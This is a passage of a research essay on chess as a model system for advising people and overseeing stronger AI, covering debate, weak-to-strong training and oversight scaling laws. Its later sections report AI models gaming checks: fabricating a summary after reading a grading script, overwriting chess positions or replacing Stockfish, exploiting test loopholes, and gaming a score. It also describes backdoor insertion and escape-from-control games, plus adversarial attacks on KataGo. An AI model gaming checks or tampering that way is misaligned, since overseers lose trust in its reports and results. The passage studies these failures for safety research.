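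The developers first used a setting called Contempt, which specifies how much weaker the engine's opponent is. Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, gives the example of an opponent rated 400 points lower, against whom Leela looks for sharper play. The setting worked badly when several pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board. The developers therefore switched to a network trained for odds games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* reports that this training used a model of human play in general. A commenter there identifies the model as Maia but isn't certain of the details.

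Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares matches before and after the switch. David Navara scored 70% in ten games against the earlier version, which played without a knight. Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, scored 32% in 14 games against the new network. Two short matches can't show exactly how much the network contributed, but later results also suggest that it helped. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, scored 12.5% in 16 knight-odds games, and that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 earlier games.

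Strong players often lose to Leela Chess Zero even with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that grandmasters from the top 50 scored about 25% in 59 blitz games at rook odds. In the tournament itself, players had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, and there were prize money and measures against cheating. Players with an average rating of 2166 scored 29% in 31 rook-odds games, although Leela was playing at blitz speed against up to 12 of them at once. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97% by Lichess's measure.

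More time helps people. The organisers estimate that players perform about 600 rating points better at the slow time limit than in blitz, and that a fair match at rook odds would then need an opponent rated about 2400. Practice may also help. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a losing record on his first day but finished with 20 points to 14, the only winning score. He said many earlier fast games against the queen-odds version had prepared him.

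Leela still loses points when its assumption about the opponent is wrong. It plays as if the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, though Leela would probably have beaten many of them.

These results show that a program in an objectively lost position can still find positions that people mishandle, but they don't show that people would take its advice. Someone playing against Leela knows it is her opponent and chooses all her own moves. A deceptive adviser would also have to get her to follow a bad recommendation.

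### One adviser or two

Larger experiments on untrustworthy advice use questions and answers instead of chess moves. In one setup, called consultancy, a single strong adviser argues for one answer to a weaker judge. In the original version, the experimenters tell the adviser which side to take, so it argues for a wrong answer half the time, much like an oracle with a 50% chance of being friendly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Khan and colleagues that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and therefore became less accurate.

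Debate adds a second adviser who argues for the other answer, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the advisers could quote from a text hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak language models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, which uses a single adviser, when the judge saw everything. Part of the gain in the first study may therefore have come from the quotes, which gave the judge evidence from the hidden text.

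Recchia and colleagues tested a simple method related to debate with 192 participants. The participants answered difficult questions while talking to a language model that they knew was usually right, and which was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a small loss in accuracy on the questions it got right could cancel a larger gain on the others. For example, a 3-point loss would cancel a 9-point gain.

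In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had done better than either alone. They concluded that people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a second adviser is useful. One language model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was consultancy with the same proposer and no critic:

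| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Share the stronger model and the judge solve alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |

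The gains are measured in macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. A judge that approved everything could still score well on plain accuracy. If 70% of solutions were correct, it would be right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 41%.

The two small differences could easily be due to chance. In the other three pairings, debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less after reading the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique was nearly as good as a full debate. With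 only five pairings, the explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis. The tasks also all had answers that a program could verify.

Alex could judge many of the suggested moves, while Willis's reader couldn't follow the decisive line, and both cases fit the idea that the weaker player needs to be able to check claims. But Elasky and colleagues let their critics argue for whichever side they thought right. A greater advantage over the judge makes an honest critic more useful, but it works against the judge when the critic lies. Elasky and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared oversight in four games. For a given gap in strength, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system got stronger.

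Researchers could use chess to separate the effect of a critic's skill from that of its honesty. They could choose positions with known best moves, vary the critic's strength and have it lie in a known share of cases. Language models connected to engines could fill every role at first, producing thousands of decisions, and human players could then judge a smaller set.

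## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger player?

A player who gets advice during a game has to judge each recommendation. People can also influence a stronger system during its training, by labelling examples with the answers they think are right. When they can't tell which chess move is best, some of their labels will be wrong, and a system that reproduced those labels perfectly would play no better than they do. But a strong system may already have learned most of what it needs from other data, in which case the labels only have to show it what the task is.

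Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small language model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the superhuman system.

### A small model labels the puzzles

A Lichess puzzle consists of a position and the best moves that follow. The researchers gave each model the moves that had led to the position and asked it for the first move of the solution. Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

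1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on 50,000 puzzles with the correct answers, then have it label another 50,000.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train a second copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have achieved with perfect labels.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores on new puzzles:

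PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles, the student 50% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 10 of the 40 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 25%. A PGR of zero means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 100% means that the imperfect labels worked as well as correct ones.

In chess, the PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. On 22 language tasks, such as answering science questions, it rose with student size, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.

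PGR can fall even when the student doesn't get worse. If an even larger student in the example also scored 50% but had a ceiling of 90%, its PGR would be 20%. Similarly, in the chess results, accuracy under a weak supervisor levelled off as students grew, and may have dropped for the largest, so most of the additional ability went unused.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they repeated some wrong answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes.

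Since small gaps between supervisor and student caused less trouble, Burns and colleagues crossed a large gap in several steps. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for the next one, with two intermediate models before the final student. With this method, called bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks, and not at all in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

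### What the student already knew

The models' initial training data included chess games, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher. The students had therefore trained on many good moves before they received any labels. Burns and colleagues also tested models with no puzzle training, and some of these solved more puzzles than identical models trained on labels from a much weaker supervisor.

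A student can therefore beat its supervisor even though training made it worse. The PGR doesn't measure this decline because it leaves out the student's score before training. If the supervisor scores 20%, the ceiling is 60%, and the student drops from 45% to 40% during training, the PGR is a respectable 50%.

Burns and colleagues point out that these early games make their experiment easier than the problem it represents. Human games contain examples of strong play, which the labels only have to bring out, but people can't provide examples of superhuman play. A system that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, might be harder to train with weak labels.

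The experiment may also understate how readily future systems would copy their supervisors' mistakes. The students had never learned to predict a small language model's mistakes, whereas future systems may be very good at predicting people. Maia-3 already predicts more than half of human moves, so a student with similar knowledge could easily reproduce a human supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results with human supervisors, for instance by having third graders supervise today's strongest models.

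### Choosing which labels to trust

If wrong labels are the problem, one solution is to leave them out. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested this on Lichess puzzles with two families of openly available language models. They trained a small additional network that used the supervisor's internal state, as it finished giving its move, to estimate the probability that the move was right. The student then learned only from the labels with the highest estimates, and at least 93% of those labels were correct.

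| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor's score | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, trusted labels | Student, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

By the formula above, the filter raised the PGR from 68% to 97% for Qwen3-4B but only from 38% to 50% for OLMo2-13B. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 76% for OLMo2-13B because they measure progress from the untrained student instead of the supervisor. Every untrained model scored 0% in their evaluation, so the students may have improved partly by learning the required answer format, which they could have learned even from wrong labels.

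For Qwen3-14B the PGR was 113%, so the trusted labels appear to have been better than correct answers. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The model in the last column learned from randomly chosen puzzles, while the filter often chose easier ones. When trained on correct answers to the same puzzles the filter had chosen, Qwen3-14B scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the trusted labels. The ceiling in such experiments therefore depends on the training method used to set it.

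A student can also outscore its supervisor without being a stronger model. An OLMo2-1B student scored 34.7% after training on unfiltered labels from an OLMo2-1B supervisor that scored 28.5%. The extra training must account for that gain, and may account for some of the larger students' gains too.

Training in steps, with each student supervising the next, helped again. Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% this way, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Without the filter, training in steps added only one percentage point.

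The filter needs examples with known answers, which people would lack if they could no longer judge the best moves. Trained on 1,000 such puzzles, it ranked a correct label above a wrong one 84% of the time, rising to 96% with 50,000 puzzles. A filter trained on chess did little better than chance on general-knowledge questions, but in mathematics, a filter trained on easier problems also worked on harder ones. People might therefore be able to train a filter on positions they understand and use it on positions they don't, though the chess experiment drew its training and test puzzles from the same collection.

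Puzzle scores may also be a poor measure of general chess ability. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that a small model built for puzzles couldn't generalise beyond them, even though it found the first move 70.3% of the time, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a larger language model tested on a different sample. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models play decently in positions that resemble their training data and much worse elsewhere. A student that recovers the whole gap on puzzles might still play ordinary middlegames badly.

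*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that C1-4B solves more puzzles than Gemini-3-Flash, the model that wrote the explanations it learned from. But those explanations also drew on expert chess knowledge, so the supervision was stronger than Gemini-3-Flash itself.

A high PGR on one set of data may not carry over to other data. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic spent a week improving training methods for a small chat model and reached a PGR of 23%. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that the copies sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared in production.

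### Learning only from weak players

Some of the students in these experiments had already been trained on good chess, and the others may have been. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoided this complication by training models from scratch on the games of weak players. They trained separate models on 2023 Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model learned to continue the written record of a game without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

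The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels. The models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both performed at about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The first two models managed this only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model uses its probabilities to pick a move. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At *T* = 0.1, a model that gives two moves 60% and 40% plays the first about 98% of the time. When *T* is near zero, the model almost always plays its most likely move.

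Why is a low temperature necessary? Let f₁ to f_k be the policies of *k* players, and let R(f) be the average result of policy f. A model that imitates the whole group perfectly and plays at *T* = 1 follows the average of their policies, so its result is

R = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / *k*

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the model can't do better than the best player. This proof assumes that all players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data.

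At a low temperature, the model plays the move that the players it learned from choose most often. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves, each 15% of the time. The model then plays the best move, even though each player usually doesn't. Something similar happens when players have different strengths. If one player understands endgames, another understands attacks, and both play at random elsewhere, the most common move is the right one in both kinds of position.

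The vote fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of players take a pawn that loses the game and 40% see the danger, the model takes the pawn every time and does worse than the average player. Training on more games from the same players would only reinforce the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third model didn't improve. Random slips may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. Higher-rated groups did play less varied moves in common positions, which leaves less for a vote to correct. But the researchers could check this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, mainly openings and endgames, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

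In games by the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature to nearly zero raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. The vote seems to help most in the few positions where one player in several would blunder badly.

A human model therefore doesn't necessarily play at the level of the people it imitates. Maia, which usually plays its most likely move, was too strong for opponents rated 1100. Someone who needs a simulated player of that strength, for instance to test advice, would do better to sample moves from the model's full probability distribution and then measure its rating separately. Move-matching accuracy can't replace that measurement, because lowering the temperature changes the model's strength without changing which move it ranks first.

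Averaging also helps explain what a student can learn from weak labels. In the puzzle experiments, each supervisor gave only one answer per puzzle, but a student could still average over similar puzzles. If the supervisor missed half of all knight forks for no consistent reason, the student might learn to find them all, but if it missed every fork that began with a retreat, the student would learn to miss those too. Averaging over many human supervisors would remove their individual mistakes but not their shared misconceptions. If Kasparov is right that no human would willingly trap his own knight, even a million games wouldn't produce a majority for Caruana's winning line. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that they found no evidence that their models discovered anything beyond a human expert's ability.

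### How oversight changes with the gap

A supervisor who can't produce good labels might still catch a stronger system when it misbehaves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of success depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it, and gave every model a separate rating for each role. The formula comes from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and its adversary has rating E_H, the overseer wins with probability

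p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A deficit of 400 points gives 9%. But these ratings measure skill in a particular role, and a model with much less general ability isn't always that far behind. The researchers measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people comparing chatbots' answers, and fitted lines to show how skill in each role changes with it. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading judges. In a programming game, more capable models more often succeeded in inserting a working backdoor into a piece of code, although these backdoors were no harder to detect.

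Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which in turn checked the next. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps narrows each gap but creates more chances to fail. If a single large step works 40% of the time and three small ones each work 80% of the time, the small steps are better because all three succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³). When the adversary has the advantage even at equal general ability, a single step tends to be best.

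For a total gap of 400 Chatbot Arena points, the best number of steps gave an estimated success rate of 51.7% in debate. The rates were 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% in the programming game, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape control. All four rates fell further as the gap widened.

The debate figure sounds better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. It also holds only if the fitted lines continue without levelling off and success at one step doesn't affect the next. The models' general ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so the estimate for a 400-point gap extends the lines beyond the data. The main debate results come from 20 questions, and on one of three other question sets the judges hardly improved with general ability.

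None of the four games involved training, but Engels and colleagues note that researchers could use the same method to rate supervisors that train a stronger model with weak labels. Lichess puzzles would suit this well because each has a difficulty rating. Researchers could then separately measure how much a student learns from puzzles its supervisor usually solves and from puzzles too hard for the supervisor.

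## Where does the comparison with chess break down?

Every Lichess puzzle has a known answer and a measured difficulty, so researchers can tell exactly how good a supervisor is. Most work people may one day share with AI has no known answers or measured difficulty. The argument for using chess as a model system has four steps: predict what people of a given skill will do, predict their mistakes, choose actions they can follow up, and apply the lesson to other fields. Chess differs from other work in at least six ways that weaken one or more of these steps, although each objection has at least a partial reply.

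### Partners who want different things

Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, liked the game partly because its goal is clear. He called it "sharply defined both in allowed operations (the moves) and in the ultimate goal (checkmate)" (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*).

Methods for giving advice depend on this clarity. The gain from advice, Δ, is the difference between two expected results, so a program can calculate it only if it knows how much each result is worth to the person. Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, treatment A scores 0.9 for survival and 0.4 for quality of life, and treatment B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If she gives survival a weight of *w* and quality of life a weight of 1 − *w*, A is better for her only if

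0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) > 0.7*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* must be above two thirds. A program could predict perfectly how well she would keep to each treatment and still recommend the wrong one. She may be unable to say what her *w* is, and her family may disagree with it.

This weakens the third step, because an action that someone can follow up helps her only if it leads to an outcome she wants. The experiments with deceptive advisers don't address this problem, since those advisers try to make the player either win or lose, and everyone knows what winning and losing mean.

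Chess players don't always want the highest expected score. One may need only a draw to win a tournament, and another may want to practise a new opening. Researchers could give players private goals like these and test whether an adviser can infer them from the moves. This would teach us something about unstated goals, but little about goals on which people disagree. For now, the chess results apply most directly to tasks in which both partners clearly want the same thing, such as landing a plane safely.

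### Work without a referee

Chess researchers use a strong engine to decide which moves are blunders, how much a junior partner loses per move, and whether a grandmaster has found the right plan. Without an engine, they could still predict people's moves, but they often couldn't tell which ones were mistakes, so the second step would fail.

People who oversee advanced AI systems often have no such referee. For example, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked language models to complete a set of tasks, but the file that should have described one task was empty. A program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right format, and the models had this information. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the checking program and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.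 A supervisor who trusted the check would have recorded a success. The paper argues that such behaviour makes it harder to teach models abilities that people can't easily verify.

Still, chess is a good place to run these experiments because an engine can grade the answers. To test whether a method works when nobody can grade the answers, researchers need a way to grade them afterwards. In chess, they can hide the engine's evaluation from the supervisor during the experiment and use it only for scoring. Researchers can't do this in a hospital if nobody knows the right answers.

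The objection is stronger when a method itself relies on known answers. For example, the filter that picked out trustworthy puzzle labels learned from such answers, so it may fail where there are none, even if it does very well in chess.

### Little data about each person

Earlier attempts to model an individual player needed at least 5,000 of that person's games. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, estimate that playing that many games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it. Their system, Maia4All, needs only 20 games.

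It starts from Maia-2, which represents each rating group by a list of numbers. It replaces the groups with 1,100 individual players, called prototypes, choosing 100 who had played many games from each of 11 rating groups. Each prototype has a separate list, and the network learned from up to about 2,500 games per person. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves most resemble hers and averages their lists to make hers. Further training on her games adjusts only that list.

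The test used 110 new players. The table shows the percentage of their moves that each version predicted correctly:

| Version | 20 games per person | 500 games per person |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, not adapted to the person | 51.46 | 51.46 |
| Maia-2, adapted without prototypes | 51.89 | 51.95 |
| Maia4All, starting from the person's rating | 52.49 | 53.08 |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.22 | 53.65 |

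Maia4All's accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point when it has 20 games from a player instead of 500. Having little data about one person is therefore a much smaller problem than it seemed, provided there is plenty of data about other people. The prototypes alone contributed up to 2.75 million games, in addition to what Maia-2 had already learned. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that newer fields may have no such records.

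They also tried the method on writing, with 100 prolific authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as prototypes. Given about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from each of 30 other authors, a language model that started from similar prototypes made better predictions for 22 authors and worse ones for eight. The average gain was small. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, fell by less than 2%.

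Other fields usually have far less human data than chess. The first Overcooked study had about 16 games between people per kitchen, and the pretrial study had 50 judgements per participant. In three-player Hanabi, too little human data made an agent a much worse partner. Scarce data mainly harms the first step, but the next two steps rely on that step's predictions.

### More than one kind of skill

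You can tell a lot about how someone will play from their chess rating. When Tang and colleagues plotted the lists of numbers that Maia4All had chosen for new players, the players lay roughly along a line from weaker to stronger, although the program had matched them by their moves. But they were also spread out around the line, and this spread matters. With 20 games, starting from similar players was 0.7 percentage points better than starting from players with the same rating (last two rows of the table).

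Skill at work is probably much less uniform than skill at chess. A lawyer might be right about 95% of contract questions and 45% of tax questions, and get equal numbers of both, while a program is right 80% of the time on either kind. If the program is given only her overall accuracy of 70%, it will always advise her, and if she always follows the advice, she will be right 80% of the time. If it is given her accuracy on each kind of question, it will advise her only about tax, and she will be right 87.5% of the time.

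A single rating can thus mislead a program about what a person will do and what help she needs, which affects the first three steps when they are applied outside chess. Even in chess, seniors built for Maia did worse than Leela when their junior was an equally strong program that made different mistakes.

One solution is to describe people by their decisions instead of a rating, as Maia4All does when it looks for similar players. This requires records of many other people's decisions, so it works best in fields with as much data as chess. Researchers could also make chess a better test by recruiting players with uneven abilities, such as strong attackers who play endgames badly, and checking whether an adviser adapts to each kind of position.

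### Agents that can leave the board

A chess engine can only choose among legal moves, but a language model that controls a computer can also change the files that store the game. Klein's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* reports that when Palisade Research asked language models in 2025 to beat Stockfish, some overwrote the position or replaced Stockfish in the code.

The method that Jacob and colleagues used to keep an engine close to human play shows why this difference matters. It multiplies the human probability of each action by e^(Q/λ), where Q is the expected result and λ sets the weight of the penalty for unusual behaviour. Suppose an agent is losing, so every legal move is worth about 0, but it could alter the stored position to record a win, worth 1. Suppose people would do this once in a million cases. With λ at 0.1, the multiplier for tampering is about 22,000, and the agent tampers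 about 2% of the time. With λ at 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the agent tampers more than 99% of the time. In chess, illegal moves have a probability of exactly zero, which stays zero whatever the multiplier.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how often language models exploit loopholes in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, the model could reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, it had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer. All the leading models they tested exploited loopholes at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often.

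They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited loopholes more often, by 32% to 170%. Letting models give up, or explicitly forbidding a particular exploit, reduced this behavior a good deal but didn't eliminate it. Some of the settings were artificial, and the models' output sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test, so the rates could differ in ordinary use.

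AI companies have reported similar failures in their own systems. Anthropic explained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests at least partly because its training had rewarded this. The copies of Claude that Anthropic later set to work on weak-to-strong training also found unexpected ways to game their score. Both systems exploited the measure that people used to check their work. A chess engine limited to legal moves can't do this, because winning the game is what its operators want.

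The fourth step is therefore unsafe if it treats a good chess partner as evidence that an agent will stay within its instructions. Hamade and colleagues never made that inference. They studied a partner whose goal is to help but which misjudges what people can do, a problem that remains even if an agent never tampers with anything. Chess can also be convenient for studying tampering, because researchers can give an agent access to the game's files and know for certain whether it won by legal moves. But such an experiment tests how the agent uses a computer and gives little evidence of how well it understands human players.

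### Copying people without knowing their reasons

A model of human play is supposed to reproduce mistakes. Tang and colleagues aim to learn "a flawed, human value function". Whether this is a problem depends on what people use the model for. A practice opponent should make human mistakes and an adviser needs to predict them, but an adviser that just recommended the most likely human move would sometimes recommend a blunder.

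Mistakes are harder to separate from good decisions in fields that have no equivalent of a chess engine to evaluate them. If loan officers have unfairly rejected some applicants, a model of their decisions will learn to reject similar people, and no engine can identify which of its predictions should not be copied.

Predicting what someone will do also doesn't explain why she does it. Suppose two players offer to exchange queens. One wants a draw, and the other hasn't noticed that the resulting endgame is lost. A model may predict both offers correctly, but only the second player needs a warning. Maia4All's matching network could pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time from about 20 games, so players evidently have recognisable habits, but this doesn't tell us the reasons for them. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that move-matching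 accuracy also fails to account for the natural variability of human decisions.

The first step therefore gives only a partial understanding of the person, and the third step sometimes needs more than that. The two senses of alignment also differ here, because a system could act like a person in every case researchers have checked and still have different aims. Experiments can help when recorded games don't show why a player chose a move. If the first player stops offering the exchange when she needs a win but the second keeps offering it, they probably have different reasons for offering it.

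### How superhuman is a superhuman program?

All four steps assume that the program is better than people, which is true for chess and Go in ordinary games. But a program can be far better on average and still have weaknesses that a beginner could avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This opponent loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

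Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. One added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, another alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds, and the third used a different kind of neural network. KataGo learned to beat attackers it had trained against, but new ones still found ways to win:

| Program under attack | Rounds of search per move | Attacker's win rate |
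|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo without a defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most rows involve different attackers, so the table doesn't rank the defences, but it shows that none of them solved the problem. Both groups of researchers had considered Go a favourable case for the defender, because the programs are far stronger than people and an attacker can only make legal moves.

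These results show that a program can be superhuman but still far from the unexploitable policy that self-play should in principle produce. They also show that an engine's evaluations are not fully reliable, since it may give a confident but wrong evaluation of a position where a person would see the danger. However, the results concern Go, so they don't prove that Stockfish or Leela has a similar weakness.

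This is partly good news for human oversight. A person who sometimes spoils an engine's good moves helps only if the engine errs often enough. A strong engine rarely errs in ordinary play, but an attacker can lead it into positions where it does. Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily handle the positions in which KataGo fails. An amateur who knew what to look for might therefore improve KataGo's results against such an attacker, even if she would worsen them against anyone else.

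### Fruit flies bred for speed

These differences don't necessarily rule out chess as a model, because a model system can be useful because it is easy to study. John McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credits the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod with comparing chess in the 1960s to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly used in genetics. McCarthy imagines somebody asking the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan why he doesn't study elephants, which are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks and cost little to feed, and that thousands of them fit in a bottle.

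A model system is valuable because it lets researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. Hamade and colleagues gave both teams the same junior and the same coin tosses, so only the seniors could explain a lasting difference in results. No hospital could run such an experiment, because two programs would have to work with the same doctor on the same patients thousands of times, and the doctor would have to forget each trial before the next.

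Fruit flies differ from people in many ways, but geneticists can learn about people from them because much of inheritance works similarly in both. A finding from chess can likewise apply to other tasks if it depends on something they share with chess. For example, the value of a move depends on who has to continue the game. In any task where a person must build on a machine's earlier decisions, the value of those decisions also depends on the person, even if the task has no ratings or fixed set of legal moves. But a claim about what an agent will do with access to a computer can't rest on how engines choose chess moves.

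A convenient model can lead a field away from important questions. According to Ensmenger, the fruit fly encouraged research on how traits are inherited, while embryology suffered. He argues that computer chess similarly drew AI researchers toward deep search, which won tournaments but led to few fundamental insights.

In 1989, McCarthy divided the computer-chess community into sportsmen and businessmen, neither of whom had much reason to publish how their programs worked. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he compared the field in *AI as Sport* (1997) to what genetics would be if geneticists bred flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He regretted that programmers had used computing power in place of human ways of thinking, such as considering only promising moves, rejecting a move because a similar one failed elsewhere, and often dividing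 a position into parts. He suggested tournaments with strict limits on computation, and others in which players could consult computers.

Research on human-like play addresses much of this complaint. It studies what people do and what helps them, not just which program wins, and the code and data for *Chessformer* are public. McCarthy had also noted in 1989 that a program's evaluation of a position may not correspond to what a person does there. Models of human play are meant to close that gap.

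Researchers risk starting another race, this time for move-matching accuracy. A model that predicts another percentage point of human moves may be a better adviser, but researchers have to test that separately. Higher accuracy also doesn't mean the model chooses moves the way people do, which is what interested McCarthy most.

He describes an endgame in which White's king can walk around the pawns and capture one, while Black's king has to stay near another pawn to stop it from becoming a queen. Once a person has seen this plan, it hardly matters whether it takes 10 moves or 14. Programs at the 1989 world computer championship also solved the position, but by searching through moves. A model of human play might correctly predict that White will begin the walk, even if the model contains nothing like the plan. Barthelemy's formula for following engine lines multiplies the chances of finding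 each move, so it would rate the longer walk as harder.

*Chessformer* comes somewhat closer to what McCarthy wanted, because it looks inside its networks and finds features for familiar ideas such as forks and pins. But these features show how a network represents chess, and people may think about it differently. McCarthy's own test was a board 32 squares wide. He expected people to play almost as well on it as on a normal board, because they would divide it into parts. Maia-3 can't take such a board as input, because its design allows for exactly 64 squares.
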